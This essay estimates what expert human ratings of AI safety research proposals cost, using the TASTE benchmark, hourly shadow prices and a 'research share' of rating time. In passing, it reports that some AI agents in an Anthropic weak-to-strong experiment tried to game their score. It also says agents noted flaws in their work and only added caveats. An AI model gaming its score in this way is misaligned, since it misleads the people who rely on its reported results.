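The score on each test was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the scores on three to five tests, which rewards methods that work on all of them. With two tests, closing 90% of the gap on one and 10% on the other gives √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%, while closing half the gap on each gives 50%. A method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count. For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen.

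For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas of their own, covering seven of the faults. Each had written a paper on at least one of the faults and was paid $150 an hour for up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents overtook that idea after 6.4 hours on average. Starting from a human idea made no difference to the agents' performance.

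An agent costs about $4 an hour, so the comparison in money is:

- 5 agents × 6.4 hours × $4 = $128
- 8 hours of a researcher's time × $150 = $1,200
- $128 ÷ 8 hours = $16 to replace each hour of the researcher's time, plus the cost of chips

The comparison was uneven because the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and so owed something to luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers at frontier laboratories might do better with more time and resources. So $16 is too low for an expert who can run experiments, but eight hours of an expert's untested ideas are worth very little to a laboratory.

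The agents' methods may also work on models that companies sell, which was in doubt after Anthropic's earlier experiment found no significant gain at that scale. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only those ten faults.

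The $16 figure, like the $4 from TasteVal, applies only where a test already exists. Someone has to decide what counts as deception and build several tests for it, because agents that worked towards a single test found fixes that didn't carry over to other tests. Some faults may appear only when a model works alone for days, and nobody has a test for faults they haven't thought of. For problems such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal, a good measure of success is hard to define.

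Cheap agents can make an hour of this remaining work more valuable. Suppose fixing a new fault is worth $1 million, and people need 1,000 hours to build good tests and another 1,000 to find a fix. Each hour is worth $500 on average. If five agents can find the fix in a 48-hour run for about $960, people only need to build the tests, and each hour they spend is worth almost $1,000. The people who can build such tests are often the ones a laboratory would want as raters.

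## How long a rating takes and what it costs at each price

The cost of a rating depends on the rater's hourly price and how long the rating takes. Few studies record the time, but Baig and colleagues give a full schedule for TASTE, which makes it a good worked example. TASTE is a set of 92 pairs of AI-written safety proposals, each pair labelled with the proposal an experienced researcher preferred. It was designed to test whether AI models can judge research, but a laboratory could collect training ratings in the same way.

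### Ninety hours of rating

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals of 200 to 280 words, three for each of 45 prompts. One prompt asked for research that would help people anticipate attacks that a safety system had not been tested against. Ten researchers from MATS and from Constellation, an independent research centre, rated the proposals. They had six months to four years of experience in AI safety, and most were probably less senior than the people who cost a frontier laboratory $1,000 an hour.

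Four researchers rated each prompt. They took the prompts in groups of five and spent 90 minutes alone on each group. For every prompt they read the three proposals side by side, scored each from 1 to 5, recorded how confident they were and added comments. A 1 meant typical output from a language model, and a 5 meant an idea worthy of a full-time alignment researcher. The four then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements for 60 minutes and revised their scores. The total time follows from this schedule:

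- 45 prompts ÷ 5 = 9 groups
- 9 groups × 4 researchers × 2.5 hours = 90 researcher-hours
- 135 proposals × 4 researchers = 540 ratings
- 90 hours ÷ 540 ratings = 10 minutes per rating
- 90 hours ÷ 92 pairs = 59 minutes per pair

Raters spent six of the ten minutes working alone and four in discussion. Reading 250 words takes about a minute, which left about five minutes to think, score and comment. That isn't long for deciding whether a four-month project is worth doing. The 90-hour figure is accurate only if everyone kept to the schedule and revising the scores took no extra time.

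### The price of a pair

The table shows the cost of the same 90 hours at five hourly rates. Jaffe and Sherburn used $119 an hour for the experts in TasteVal, and the other four rates come from the earlier estimates based on pay.

| Price of an hour | One rating (10 minutes) | One pair (59 minutes) | All 90 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $119, experts in TasteVal | $20 | $116 | $10,700 |
| $330, marginal hour of a typical senior researcher | $55 | $323 | $29,700 |
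| $642, average Anthropic employee | $107 | $628 | $57,800 |
| $1,000, typical senior researcher | $167 | $978 | $90,000 |
| $31,250, Matt Deitke's reported package | $5,210 | $30,600 | $2.81 million |

The raters' pay was probably closest to the top row. Baig and colleagues say only that they paid "professional rates". Chen and colleagues paid researchers with similar experience $150 an hour, and at that rate a TASTE pair would cost $147. The bottom row overstates the loss even if Deitke did the rating himself. If one more hour of his time is worth $5,200, as estimated earlier, a pair would cost about $5,100.

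These prices leave out the time spent designing the study, recruiting the raters and analysing the results, as well as the work of the full-time researchers who wrote the 93 proposals the model started from. They also leave out another 24 prompts that four of the ten researchers rated. The four agreed much less often on these, and Baig and colleagues kept the ratings out of the benchmark. If all four followed the same schedule, this rating took another 48 hours. Including it brings the time for each of the 92 pairs to an hour and a half, or $963 at $642 an hour.

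### What the hours bought

To check the ratings, Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference matched that of other researchers outside the discussion. Before discussion, the agreement rate was 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, it was 68% for ratings in which the researcher reported strong confidence and an estimated 77% on the 92 final pairs.

After discussion, agreement among strongly confident ratings rose from 59% to 68%, though the 68% is based on just 58 preferences. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57%, so the improvement probably came from what they said to each other. Across all confidence levels, agreement after discussion was 49%, slightly lower than before, but chance could explain the drop.

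The 77% is also approximate. Most of the final pairs compare proposals from different prompts, and often no other researcher had rated both. Baig and colleagues therefore drew a score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the person whose preference they were checking. This gave a clear preference for 85 of the 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues also report 83% for pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, but that covers only 50 pairs.

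Agreement can understate how often raters are right. Suppose each pair has a better proposal, and each rater independently picks it with probability p. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

A = p² + (1 − p)², which gives p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) ÷ 2.

Each rater is then right 62% of the time if the agreement rate is 53%, 80% if it is 68%, and 87% if it is 77%.

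Part of this improvement must come from choosing easier pairs. Even a perfect rater would agree only 62% of the time with someone who is right 62% of the time, so if agreement on the final pairs is 77%, the other researchers must also have found those pairs easier than usual. Most of the hard pairs dropped out, although a laboratory needs an expert's opinion most on those pairs.

### How filtering raises the cost of a label

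Discarding uncertain ratings does not recover the time people spent on them. The table shows how the cost per label changes as Baig and colleagues apply each filter. The first row includes only the 54 hours the researchers spent alone, and the other rows include all 90 hours.

| Labels kept | Number | Time per label | At $119 | At $642 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All preferences before discussion, same prompt | 328 | 10 minutes | $20 | $106 | 53% |
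| Strong confidence after discussion, same prompt | 58 | 93 minutes | $185 | $996 | 68% |
| The same, with scores at least two points apart | 18 | 5 hours | $595 | $3,210 | 83% |
| The same, adding pairs from different prompts | 166 | 33 minutes | $65 | $348 | not reported |
| Final set, with no proposal in more than ten pairs | 92 | 59 minutes | $116 | $628 | 77% |

Comparing proposals across prompts made the final labels much cheaper. If a researcher gave a 4 to a proposal about monitoring and a 2 to one about jailbreaks, the scores imply a preference that nobody had to spend time stating. But the extra pairs reuse the same ratings. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs, so the last step limits each proposal to ten pairs.

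The 92 pairs contain only 50 different proposals, so the rating took 1.8 hours per proposal in the final set, or about $1,160 at $642 an hour. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a buyer who needs 92 independent opinions would have to pay for more than 90 hours.

Majority voting is an alternative to discussion. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the majority view of three graduate students on each of 120 pairs of proposals. If each rater is right 62% of the time, a majority of three is right 68% of the time, and reaching 80% takes eleven raters. A TASTE rater working alone spent 18 minutes on a prompt with three possible pairs, or six minutes a pair, so eleven votes would take 66 minutes. A confident label after discussion takes 93 minutes, and voting would label every pair.

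The number of votes needed is very uncertain because 53% is so close to chance. If the true agreement rate were 56%, five raters would be enough. If it were 50%, each rater would be guessing and no number of votes would help. Voting also cannot correct errors that come from a mistaken belief the raters share.

### Time and pay in other studies

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) spent less time on each item by relying mostly on one person. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, which addressed arguments about AI safety, ethics, decision theory and other subjects. Five other people supplied the remaining 512 ratings. Raters scored each critique on seven scales, including how central its target was to the argument and how successfully it attacked that target. Short texts took 5 to 15 minutes to rate on average.

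If every text had been short, the 1,458 ratings would have taken 122 to 365 hours, or 8 to 23 minutes per critique. Each critique would then cost $15 to $46 at $119 an hour, and $82 to $246 at $642 an hour. The real cost was higher because some texts were long, raters discussed their largest disagreements, and Cooper rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the best AI raters. A laboratory that copied this approach would pay for far fewer ratings per item than TASTE needed, but its models would learn one person's taste.

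For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto paid 79 researchers, mostly doctoral students and postdocs, $25 for each review of a proposed project. The reviewers averaged 31.7 minutes and about 230 words per review, so they earned about $47 an hour. The 298 reviews cost $7,450 in fees. At $642 an hour, each review would have cost $339, and all of them about $101,000.

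In that experiment, human-written proposals averaged about 900 words and AI-written ones 1,190, so reviewers covered roughly 30 to 40 words a minute. TASTE's raters worked at a similar pace during their six minutes alone. Reviewing time seems to grow roughly in proportion to length, at least for texts of this size.

Longer reviews did not produce much more agreement. Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each proposal into two halves, and the halves agreed 56.1% of the time on which proposals belonged near the top or bottom. This measure differs from TASTE's, so the closeness to 53% may be a coincidence. Baig and colleagues also tried proposals of about 500 words without discussion or confidence ratings, and agreement was again about 50%. They concluded that the reviewers would have needed both more time and a discussion.

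Half an hour is a reasonable estimate for rating a 1,000-word research plan, the length that Ye and Benton used for training. Their lightest version for experiment plans began with 3,000 judgements, which would take human experts 1,500 hours and cost $178,500 at $119 an hour or $963,000 at $642. Each later round of 1,500 judgements would add half that amount. Rating all 100,000 plans would take 25 working years and cost $32 million at $642 an hour. These totals assume one rater per plan and no discussion, and TASTE's researchers barely agreed on ratings of this kind.

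A rater who doesn't know the field also needs time to prepare. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each TasteVal expert for 4 to 16 hours of reading about the topic before the task, even though all of them had related research experience. At $119 an hour, that is $476 to $1,904 per expert. The preparation cost per proposal is much lower for someone who rates hundreds of proposals on one subject than for someone who rates five on unfamiliar subjects.

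### From a proposal to a finished paper

Reviewing a full 10,000-word paper at the speeds above would take about four to six hours, because the reader has to check the methods and results as well as the idea. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, pays $300 to $450 per evaluation project and $57.50 an hour for committee work, according to its *Management Committee Members*. If it values evaluators' time at the committee rate, the fee covers about five to eight hours, which is similar to the first estimate.

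Other fees are lower. Under its *Peer Review Guidelines*, ResearchHub offers $150 per accepted review, paid in its own cryptocurrency, but only to the best two reviewers of each paper. A journal described in Times Higher Education's *Can journals that pay peer reviewers succeed?* pays $100. If a review takes six hours, fees of $100 to $450 work out to $17 to $75 an hour. Six hours of an average Anthropic employee's time costs about $3,850.

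Reviewers of finished papers agree more often than reviewers of ideas. Si and colleagues report agreement scores of 56.1% for ideas, 66% for papers at one leading AI conference in 2021, and 71.9% for papers on language models at another in 2024. Having results probably helps, because reviewers no longer have to guess whether the method works. So the extra hours spent reviewing a paper may make the rating more reliable as well as more detailed.

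AI can now write some of these long reviews. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews by well-paid experts, who had read each paper in full and written at least a page and a half of advice. Former journal editors and another AI model judged Claude's reviews better without being told which were which. The papers came from many academic fields, and the reviews were meant to help authors revise, so the result may not extend to deciding whether an alignment method is safe to rely on.

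### When someone has to run the experiment

Testing an idea costs far more than reading about it. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out one assigned idea each. Every researcher spent more than 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing whether a person or a model had proposed the idea. At $642 an hour, 100 hours cost $64,200, which would pay for 600 ten-minute ratings. All 43 projects would have cost at least $2.76 million at that price.

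AI-written ideas scored higher than human ideas as proposals, but human ideas scored higher on many measures after the experiments were run. A proposal can therefore do well across hundreds of cheap ratings and still fail when tested, and paying for more of those ratings would not reveal the mistake.

The next table compares the cost for one person at each stage. With four people, as in TASTE, the cost would be four times as high.

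| Work | Time | At $119 | At $642 | At $31,250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a proposal of 200 to 280 words, with discussion | 10 minutes | $20 | $107 | $5,210 |
| Review a proposal of about 1,000 words | 32 minutes | $63 | $339 | $16,500 |
| Review a full paper | 6 hours (assumed) | $714 | $3,850 | $187,500 |
| Carry out the idea and write up the result | 100 hours or more | $11,900 | $64,200 | $3.1 million |

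Reproducing a finished result may take less time than carrying out a new idea, because the code and data already exist. But it may take much more time if the original used thousands of chips, and compute adds to the cost of the researcher's time.

AI agents can now do some of the testing. Wang and colleagues used a coding agent to carry out two AI-written proposals, and both improved on existing methods. In Anthropic's experiments an agent cost $4 to $22 an hour, so 100 agent-hours would cost $400 to $2,200, excluding the cost of some of the chips. The expert would then spend a few hours checking whether the test was fair and what its result means. At $642 an hour, a six-hour check would cost $3,852, which is more than the agent's work.

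## Whether rating displaces research or is part of it

A six-hour check of an agent's experiment costs the full $3,852, at $642 an hour, only if it doesn't help the researcher's own work. Senior researchers already spend part of their week reading proposals, questioning results and deciding what to try next, and rating involves much the same work. If a researcher would have studied that experiment anyway, checking it takes no time away from her research.

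But rating can also displace research, because someone else usually picks what the rater reads, and for a purpose that isn't the rater's. A researcher who studies how models conceal what they know may gain little from scoring forty plans about jailbreaks, and the scoring takes an afternoon she could have spent on her own work. Rating can both contribute to research and displace it, and the cost of an hour depends on how much it does of each.

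### The research share

The research share is the part of a rating hour's value that the rater's own research would have needed anyway. It gives the net cost of the hour:

net cost = shadow price × (1 − research share).

If an hour of rating saves a researcher 24 minutes of reading for her own project, she recovers 24 ÷ 60 = 0.4 of the hour. With a shadow price of $642, the hourly cost of an average Anthropic employee, the net cost is $642 × 0.6 = $385. With the $330 estimated earlier for a typical senior researcher's marginal hour, the net cost is $198. At $642 an hour and with the same 0.4 recovered, the 90 hours of rating behind TASTE would cost $34,700 instead of $57,800.

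At a share of 0, the rating does nothing for her research and the hour costs the full $642. At a share of 1, it replaces an hour she would have spent the same way and costs nothing. The share falls below 0 when rating makes her lose time beyond the hour itself. If she needs another half hour to get back into a problem, an hour of rating takes 90 minutes of her time, so the share is −0.5 and the net cost is $963. If the same hour also saves her 24 minutes of reading, the share is −0.1 and the net cost is $706.

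The share leaves out what the laboratory gains from a better-trained model. That gain is why the laboratory pays for the rating, and including the gain in the share would count it twice.

A share of 1 is probably rare for rating that a manager has to request. A researcher who can open AI-written proposals whenever she likes will already read the ones that help her more than another hour of research would, so the manager is asking her to rate the rest. She may misjudge which proposals would help her, but on average the requested hours should be worth less to her research than the hours she chooses to spend reading proposals.

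### What gives way

American professors expect to spend about 20 hours a week on research, 7 on raising money and 24 on teaching, administration and other duties, according to *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022). If an hour of rating reduced all three in proportion, research would lose about 23 minutes. Researchers at frontier laboratories seldom teach or apply for grants, so an hour of rating would take more time from their research.

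Until recently, an hour spent rating would mostly have displaced programming. Owen interviewed eight researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024). Their accounts suggested that planning and forming hypotheses took little time and that coding and debugging took much more, even for senior people. One thought that an agent that could run a well-defined experiment would automate 60% of that researcher's time. Agents have since taken over much of this work. As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. An hour of rating is now more likely to displace thinking, directing agents or helping colleagues.

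Researchers may be able to rate while they wait for experiments. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected the time experiments take to run to hold back progress, however much thinking AI could supply. If a researcher has nothing useful to do while an experiment runs, the shadow price of her hour is close to zero, and rating is nearly free whatever its research share. But a senior researcher who oversees several projects can work on another one while she waits. If half of her rating hours fill gaps worth $100 an hour and the other half displace work worth $642 an hour, the average shadow price is $371 an hour. Short proposals suit such gaps better than full papers, which take hours to review.

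**Thinking** is the part of research that badly timed rating disrupts most. Suppose a researcher has a free four-hour afternoon and needs 20 minutes to get into a hard problem at the start and after every break. The table shows how much thinking time she loses to an hour of rating if she learns nothing from it.

| Rating that afternoon | Useful minutes left | Minutes lost | Research share | Net cost at $642 |
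|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 220 | 0 | – | – |
| One hour at the end | 160 | 60 | 0 | $642 |
| One hour in the middle | 140 | 80 | −0.33 | $856 |
| Six ten-minute ratings, spread out | 40 | 180 | −2 | $1,926 |

Spreading the ratings out triples their cost, from $107 to $321 each. The 20-minute delay in getting back to work is an assumption, but any delay makes it cheaper to rate in one sitting, as TASTE's researchers did.

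Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, found that managers and team leaders spent only 27% of their hours free of meetings, messages and switching between tools, according to HRTech Cube's *New Study Finds Employees Average Only 2–3 Hours of Focus Time*. That is a little over two hours in an eight-hour day. The data cover office workers in general, and Hubstaff has an interest in reporting a problem that its product measures. If senior researchers' days are similar, though, a laboratory can schedule short ratings around meetings and keep the uninterrupted hours for research. A proposal that takes concentration to judge would still need one of those hours.

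Rating may also take time from leisure. Professors work roughly 50 hours a week, nearly eight more than the average full-time American worker, according to *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (2023). *The European research elite* (2025) reports that the most productive researchers work more hours a week than their colleagues, 4.1 more in Poland and 6.3 more in Switzerland. In Switzerland they also do two more hours of administration. Some people evidently take on extra duties without cutting back on research, although energetic people may do more of everything.

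A salaried researcher who rates proposals on a Sunday evening gives up rest and family time, even though the laboratory pays her nothing extra for the hour. The laboratory may also lose some of her later work if she tires or leaves. Estimates of the share of rating time taken from research omit these losses, because she would not have spent that hour on research.

### What colleagues lose

Time spent helping colleagues is easy to give up because the loss shows up in someone else's work. The best evidence of the size of that loss comes from a much larger one, the death of a collaborator. Azoulay, Wang and Graff Zivin (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. They compared the coauthors in 5,267 star-coauthor pairs with similar scientists whose star collaborators had not died. After a star's death, the coauthors'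 quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover.

The fall was steeper for coauthors who worked on topics close to the star's. Former trainees lost no more than other coauthors, and neither did coauthors of stars with good connections to the main American funder of medical research. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas. MIT News reports that joint projects already under way were unaffected and that the decline appeared only several years later. A laboratory that checked its researchers' output a few months after introducing rating would miss a loss of this kind.

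Each star had 47 coauthors on average, so a 5% to 8% fall in each coauthor's output adds up to the whole output of 2.4 to 3.8 coauthors. If the loss shrank in proportion to the hours a star gave up, colleagues would lose 2.4 to 3.8 hours of work for each hour of rating, worth about $1,500 to $2,400 at $642 an hour. That estimate is almost certainly far too high, because a researcher who rates for two hours a week is still there to talk to and can give up the conversations that matter least. Azoulay and colleagues studied elite medical scientists and left out the effect on current students, so the 5% to 8% is not a measure of mentoring in an AI laboratory.

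In *Reconceptualizing Stars*, Oettl (2012) distinguished scientists' helpfulness to others from their productivity and found that the quality of coauthors' work fell when a highly helpful scientist died. A laboratory that chooses raters only by their publications could therefore take time from someone whose comments improve colleagues' drafts.

Rating could pass on some of the same ideas. A star researcher's written reasons for rejecting a proposal may help colleagues as well as the model, but only if the laboratory lets colleagues read them. A score from 1 to 5 would teach colleagues very little.

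### When judging becomes most of the job

The case for counting rating as research has become stronger as agents do more of the other research work. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. As a result, Anthropic reports, "human code review has become a new bottleneck". Its staff also have far more new ideas than the company can pursue. Anthropic says people still have the advantage in choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends.

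Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, explains why this happens. When one part of a process speeds up, the total time depends more on the other parts. Suppose researchers spend 80 hours on a project carrying out experiments and 20 hours judging plans and results. If agents cut the 80 hours of human work to 8, the project takes 28 hours and judging makes up 71% of it. Halving the remaining experiment time would then save only 4 hours, while halving the judging time would save 10.

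The same change may reach other sciences. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist quoted by Google DeepMind, thinks researchers will start the day by reviewing the experiments and analyses their agents ran overnight, then adjust the agents' direction.

Latysheva describes people judging work for their own projects, where the research share is close to 1. A laboratory that trains a model on ratings may instead need scores for 3,000 plans, most of which nobody will carry out. The rater reads and thinks in much the same way, but the scoring doesn't help her decide anything about her own project. Her research share could be near 0.9 in the morning, when she checks her agents' results, and near 0 in the afternoon, when she scores plans for a training run.

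A shortage of reviewers also makes their time more expensive. If a colleague's experiment is waiting for a senior researcher's approval, an hour she spends rating plans for training delays the experiment by an hour. Suppose the shortage doubles the shadow price from $642 to $1,284. Even at a share of 0.4, an hour of rating then costs $770, more than the $642 it cost at a share of 0 before the shortage. Anthropic's bottleneck is good evidence that judging is part of research, but it doesn't make rating for training cheap.

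AI reviewers may relieve some of the shortage. Anthropic estimates that an automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. People usually agree on what counts as a bug, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how well a model could judge an alignment proposal.

### What a rater can learn

Rating might give a researcher an idea, an error to avoid, a clearer standard for good work or a better understanding of how models fail. The closest evidence on how often this happens comes from discussions that Baig and colleagues recorded while building TASTE. They had an AI model summarise the recordings and sort 129 disagreements by main cause. The last column of the table is an interpretation of what a rater could learn from each kind of disagreement.

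| Main cause of the disagreement | Frequency | What a rater could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% | A colleague's forecast and the reasons for it |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Clearer criteria |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Little |
| One researcher did not know relevant earlier work | 9% | A useful reference |
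| Both researchers found the text confusing | 6% | Little |
| Unclear how well the proposal answered its prompt | 5% | Little |
| Other causes | 19% | Unknown |

Differences in expectations, criteria and knowledge of earlier work account for 53% of the disagreements. In one disagreement, two researchers ranked a plan to check whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces in a model. One liked it as a simple first step and had seen no papers on the question. The other found it unoriginal and described research suggesting that jailbroken models sometimes lie. Their rankings hardly changed, but the first researcher learned of related research to look into.

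These figures allow a rough estimate of the share. Discussion took 60 of every 150 minutes of rating, or 24 minutes an hour. If 53% of that time taught the raters something worth as much as their own research, it was worth about 13 minutes of research, a share of 0.21. To reach 0.4, the 36 minutes of solitary reading would have to be worth another 11. That is possible for work like TASTE but looks optimistic, because raters can disagree without learning anything, or learn things they have no use for. The 0.21 is a guess based on percentages that are themselves rough measurements, since a model did the sorting.

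New ideas are the most valuable thing a rater could find, and probably the least common. In December 2025 Baig and colleagues used an earlier system to write 40 proposals, picked the best two and entered them in a real selection round for Anthropic's Fellows programme without saying that AI had written them. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. At ten minutes each, a rater would spend 6.7 hours reading all 40 to find one proposal of middling quality. If the rater would have needed an hour to think of an equally good idea, those 6.7 hours saved one hour of research, so the share from ideas alone is 0.15.

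More recent models may offer researchers more. Anthropic took 129 moments from its researchers' work with Claude when the researcher was about to take an unhelpful detour, and had various models propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged the proposal from Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it judged the models' proposals better only about 20% of the time. A model's proposal is therefore most useful when a researcher is making a mistake, which she usually won't realize at the time.

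Rating AI-produced research makes errors easier to find. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes agents whose own automatic reviews found many of the problems that expert reviewers later raised. The agents added caveats to their findings and carried on in the same direction. They dropped their most ambitious goals within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. A researcher who has seen this once will know to check whether an agent has fixed a problem or only mentioned it.

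Alignment researchers have an unusual reason to value such errors, because many of them study models' failures. When an agent tries to game its score, as some did in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, a reviewer who studies reward hacking has found a new case of it, while a physicist reviewing the same work would only have found a bad result. For the reward hacking researcher, rating a flawed paper may have a higher research share than rating a sound one.

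### What raises and lowers the share

The quality and novelty of a proposal affect how much a rater learns from it. An expert learns almost nothing from a competent plan for a familiar experiment, but a strange plan with one good step may be worth an afternoon of the expert's time. Baig and colleagues had five models compare the novelty of paired proposals, and the comparisons correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51. A laboratory could use a cheap novelty score to pick proposals that raters will find worth reading. However, the model being trained also has to learn from ratings of dull work, since it will produce plenty.

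**Repetition** reduces the share quickly. Suppose the first proposal a researcher rates on a topic has a share of 0.6, and each further one has 90% of the share of the one before. The average share over n proposals is

0.6 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ (0.1 × n).

| Proposals rated on one topic | Average research share | Net cost of an hour at $642 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | $257 |
| 10 | 0.39 | $391 |
| 50 | 0.12 | $565 |
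| 100 | 0.06 | $603 |
| 3,000 | 0.002 | $641 |

The 0.6 and the 90% are both guesses, but any steady decline leads to a similar result. Someone who rates ten proposals could reasonably count that time as part of research. But training needs thousands of ratings, and for someone who rates that many proposals, the full hourly price is close to correct.

Dividing the work among more people raises the average share of rating time that counts as research. If 30 researchers each rate 100 of the 3,000 plans at half an hour per plan, instead of one researcher rating them all, the net cost of the 1,500 hours falls by about $56,000. But if each of the 29 extra raters needs four hours to read up on the topic, that preparation costs about $74,000, which is more than the saving. Dividing the work still makes sense when the raters already know the field, or when no single person can spare 1,500 hours.

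A rater who chooses her own items can favour work close to her research. If she can pick ten proposals from a list of a hundred, she can look for those that bear on a decision she has to make that month. Baig and colleagues recommend matching raters to their narrower areas of expertise, mainly because differing empirical expectations caused so much disagreement. Matching should also increase the share of rating time that serves the rater's own research. But the proposals she prefers to read may not be the most useful for training the model, so a laboratory might let her choose some and assign the others.

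Writing reasons takes longer than giving a score but helps the rater more with her own research. Explaining why an experiment would fail requires her to work out what she expects to happen, which she can use again in her own plans. Suppose a bare score takes 6 minutes with a share of 0.1, and a score with reasons takes 15 minutes with a share of 0.4. At $642 an hour, adding reasons raises the full cost 2.5 times, from $64 to $161, but the net cost only about 1.7 times, from $58 to $96. The times and shares are again guesses.

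Detailed advice also seems to help an AI agent doing research much more than a brief remark does. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an agent built tests for other AI models and revised them over ten rounds. A harder test counted as better if it also passed quality checks. The model Muse Spark 1.1 scored 90 out of 100 on the best test the agent built alone. A one-sentence instruction from a person about what to test lowered the score only to 84.4, while detailed instructions and a chosen set of sources lowered it to 43.5 on the same topic.

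The gain was smaller on another topic, where detailed help lowered the score of Claude Opus 5, which had no part in building the tests, from 90.7 to 84.4. Li and colleagues gave their advice before and during the work, whereas a rater usually comments afterwards. The chosen sources may also explain part of the improvement. The result still fits Ye and Benton's finding that an expert's comments trained a proxy better than scores alone.

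The next table brings these effects together for five kinds of rating. Every research share in it is a guess.

| Kind of rating | Research share | Net cost at $330 | Net cost at $642 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging agents' results for the rater's own project | 0.9 | $33 | $64 |
| A few proposals that the rater chose, with discussion | 0.4 | $198 | $385 |
| Assigned proposals, with written reasons | 0.2 | $264 | $514 |
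| Scores for a hundred or more similar plans | 0.05 | $314 | $610 |
| Single ratings that break up a quiet afternoon | −2 | $990 | $1,926 |

Large-scale training mostly requires researchers to rate proposals and similar plans assigned to them, so a share of 0.05 to 0.2 is more realistic than 0.4. The discount is then at most a fifth of the hourly price. When the rating is done can matter more than anything the rater learns from it, and a laboratory can solve the timing problem at no cost by setting aside a regular block of time.

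### How a laboratory could measure the share

Chan and colleagues propose software that uses AI to classify what is on researchers' screens and add up the time spent on each activity. Their categories separate primary research, such as designing experiments and analysing results, from work with AI, such as directing agents and reviewing their output. If reviewing rose by three hours a week and experiment design fell by two, a laboratory would have good evidence that reviewing had displaced design. Someone still has to write the software and settle the privacy questions. It also would not record thinking done away from the screen or measure how tiring an hour was.

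Even perfect time records would not show the research share, because reviewing a plan for one's own project can look the same on screen as reviewing it for a training run. The software would need a label for each review's purpose. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a finer list of more than sixty research tasks, each scored from 0 to 5 for how far AI has automated it. Researchers could use such a list to mark which of their tasks a rating had helped with.

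Asking people to remember how they spent their time is cheaper but less reliable. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI, including how they divided their time and reviewed AI's work, but has not yet analysed those answers. When METR checked the responses for errors, the most common by far was a breakdown of working time that added up to an impossible total. Respondents may also misjudge how much rating helped them. In an earlier METR study, people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average.

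A laboratory could get better answers from an experiment. It could ask a group of researchers to rate for four hours in randomly chosen weeks, then compare how they spent the rest of their time in those weeks and in the others. If they did three fewer hours of research in the rating weeks, the fourth hour came from something else. To find out what they learned from rating, the laboratory could check how often they later cited or used something they had rated.

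The simplest test needs no tracking. The laboratory could give researchers the same AI-written proposals without asking for ratings and count how many they read to the end. Researchers think those proposals are worth an hour of their time, and the research share for them is close to 1. If a researcher reads 5 out of 100, the laboratory has to pay for the time spent rating the other 95.

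## When a senior rater is worth the price

Someone still has to rate the proposals that senior researchers wouldn't choose to read, but it could be a junior researcher, an outside expert hired by the hour or a model. A laboratory should use a senior rater when the improvement in the rating is worth more than her extra net cost over the next best rater. Comparing her with no rater would give her credit for every proposal that a cheaper rater would also have judged correctly.

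Suppose a laboratory has to choose between two proposals. Let D be how much more the better one is worth, q the chance that the senior researcher picks it, and p the chance that the next best rater does. The senior researcher is worth the price if

(q − p) × D > her net cost − the other rater's net cost.

Rating the pair takes 20 minutes, at ten minutes a proposal. That costs $214 for a researcher at $642 an hour and $32 for one of Anthropic's Fellows at $96 an hour, a difference of $182. If a fifth of the time helps each rater's own research, the difference in net cost falls to $146. The table shows how much has to depend on the choice before the senior researcher is worth the extra cost.

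| How much more often the senior researcher is right | Smallest D that justifies the price |
|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | $7,300 |
| 5 points | $2,900 |
| 10 points | $1,500 |
| 17 points | $860 |

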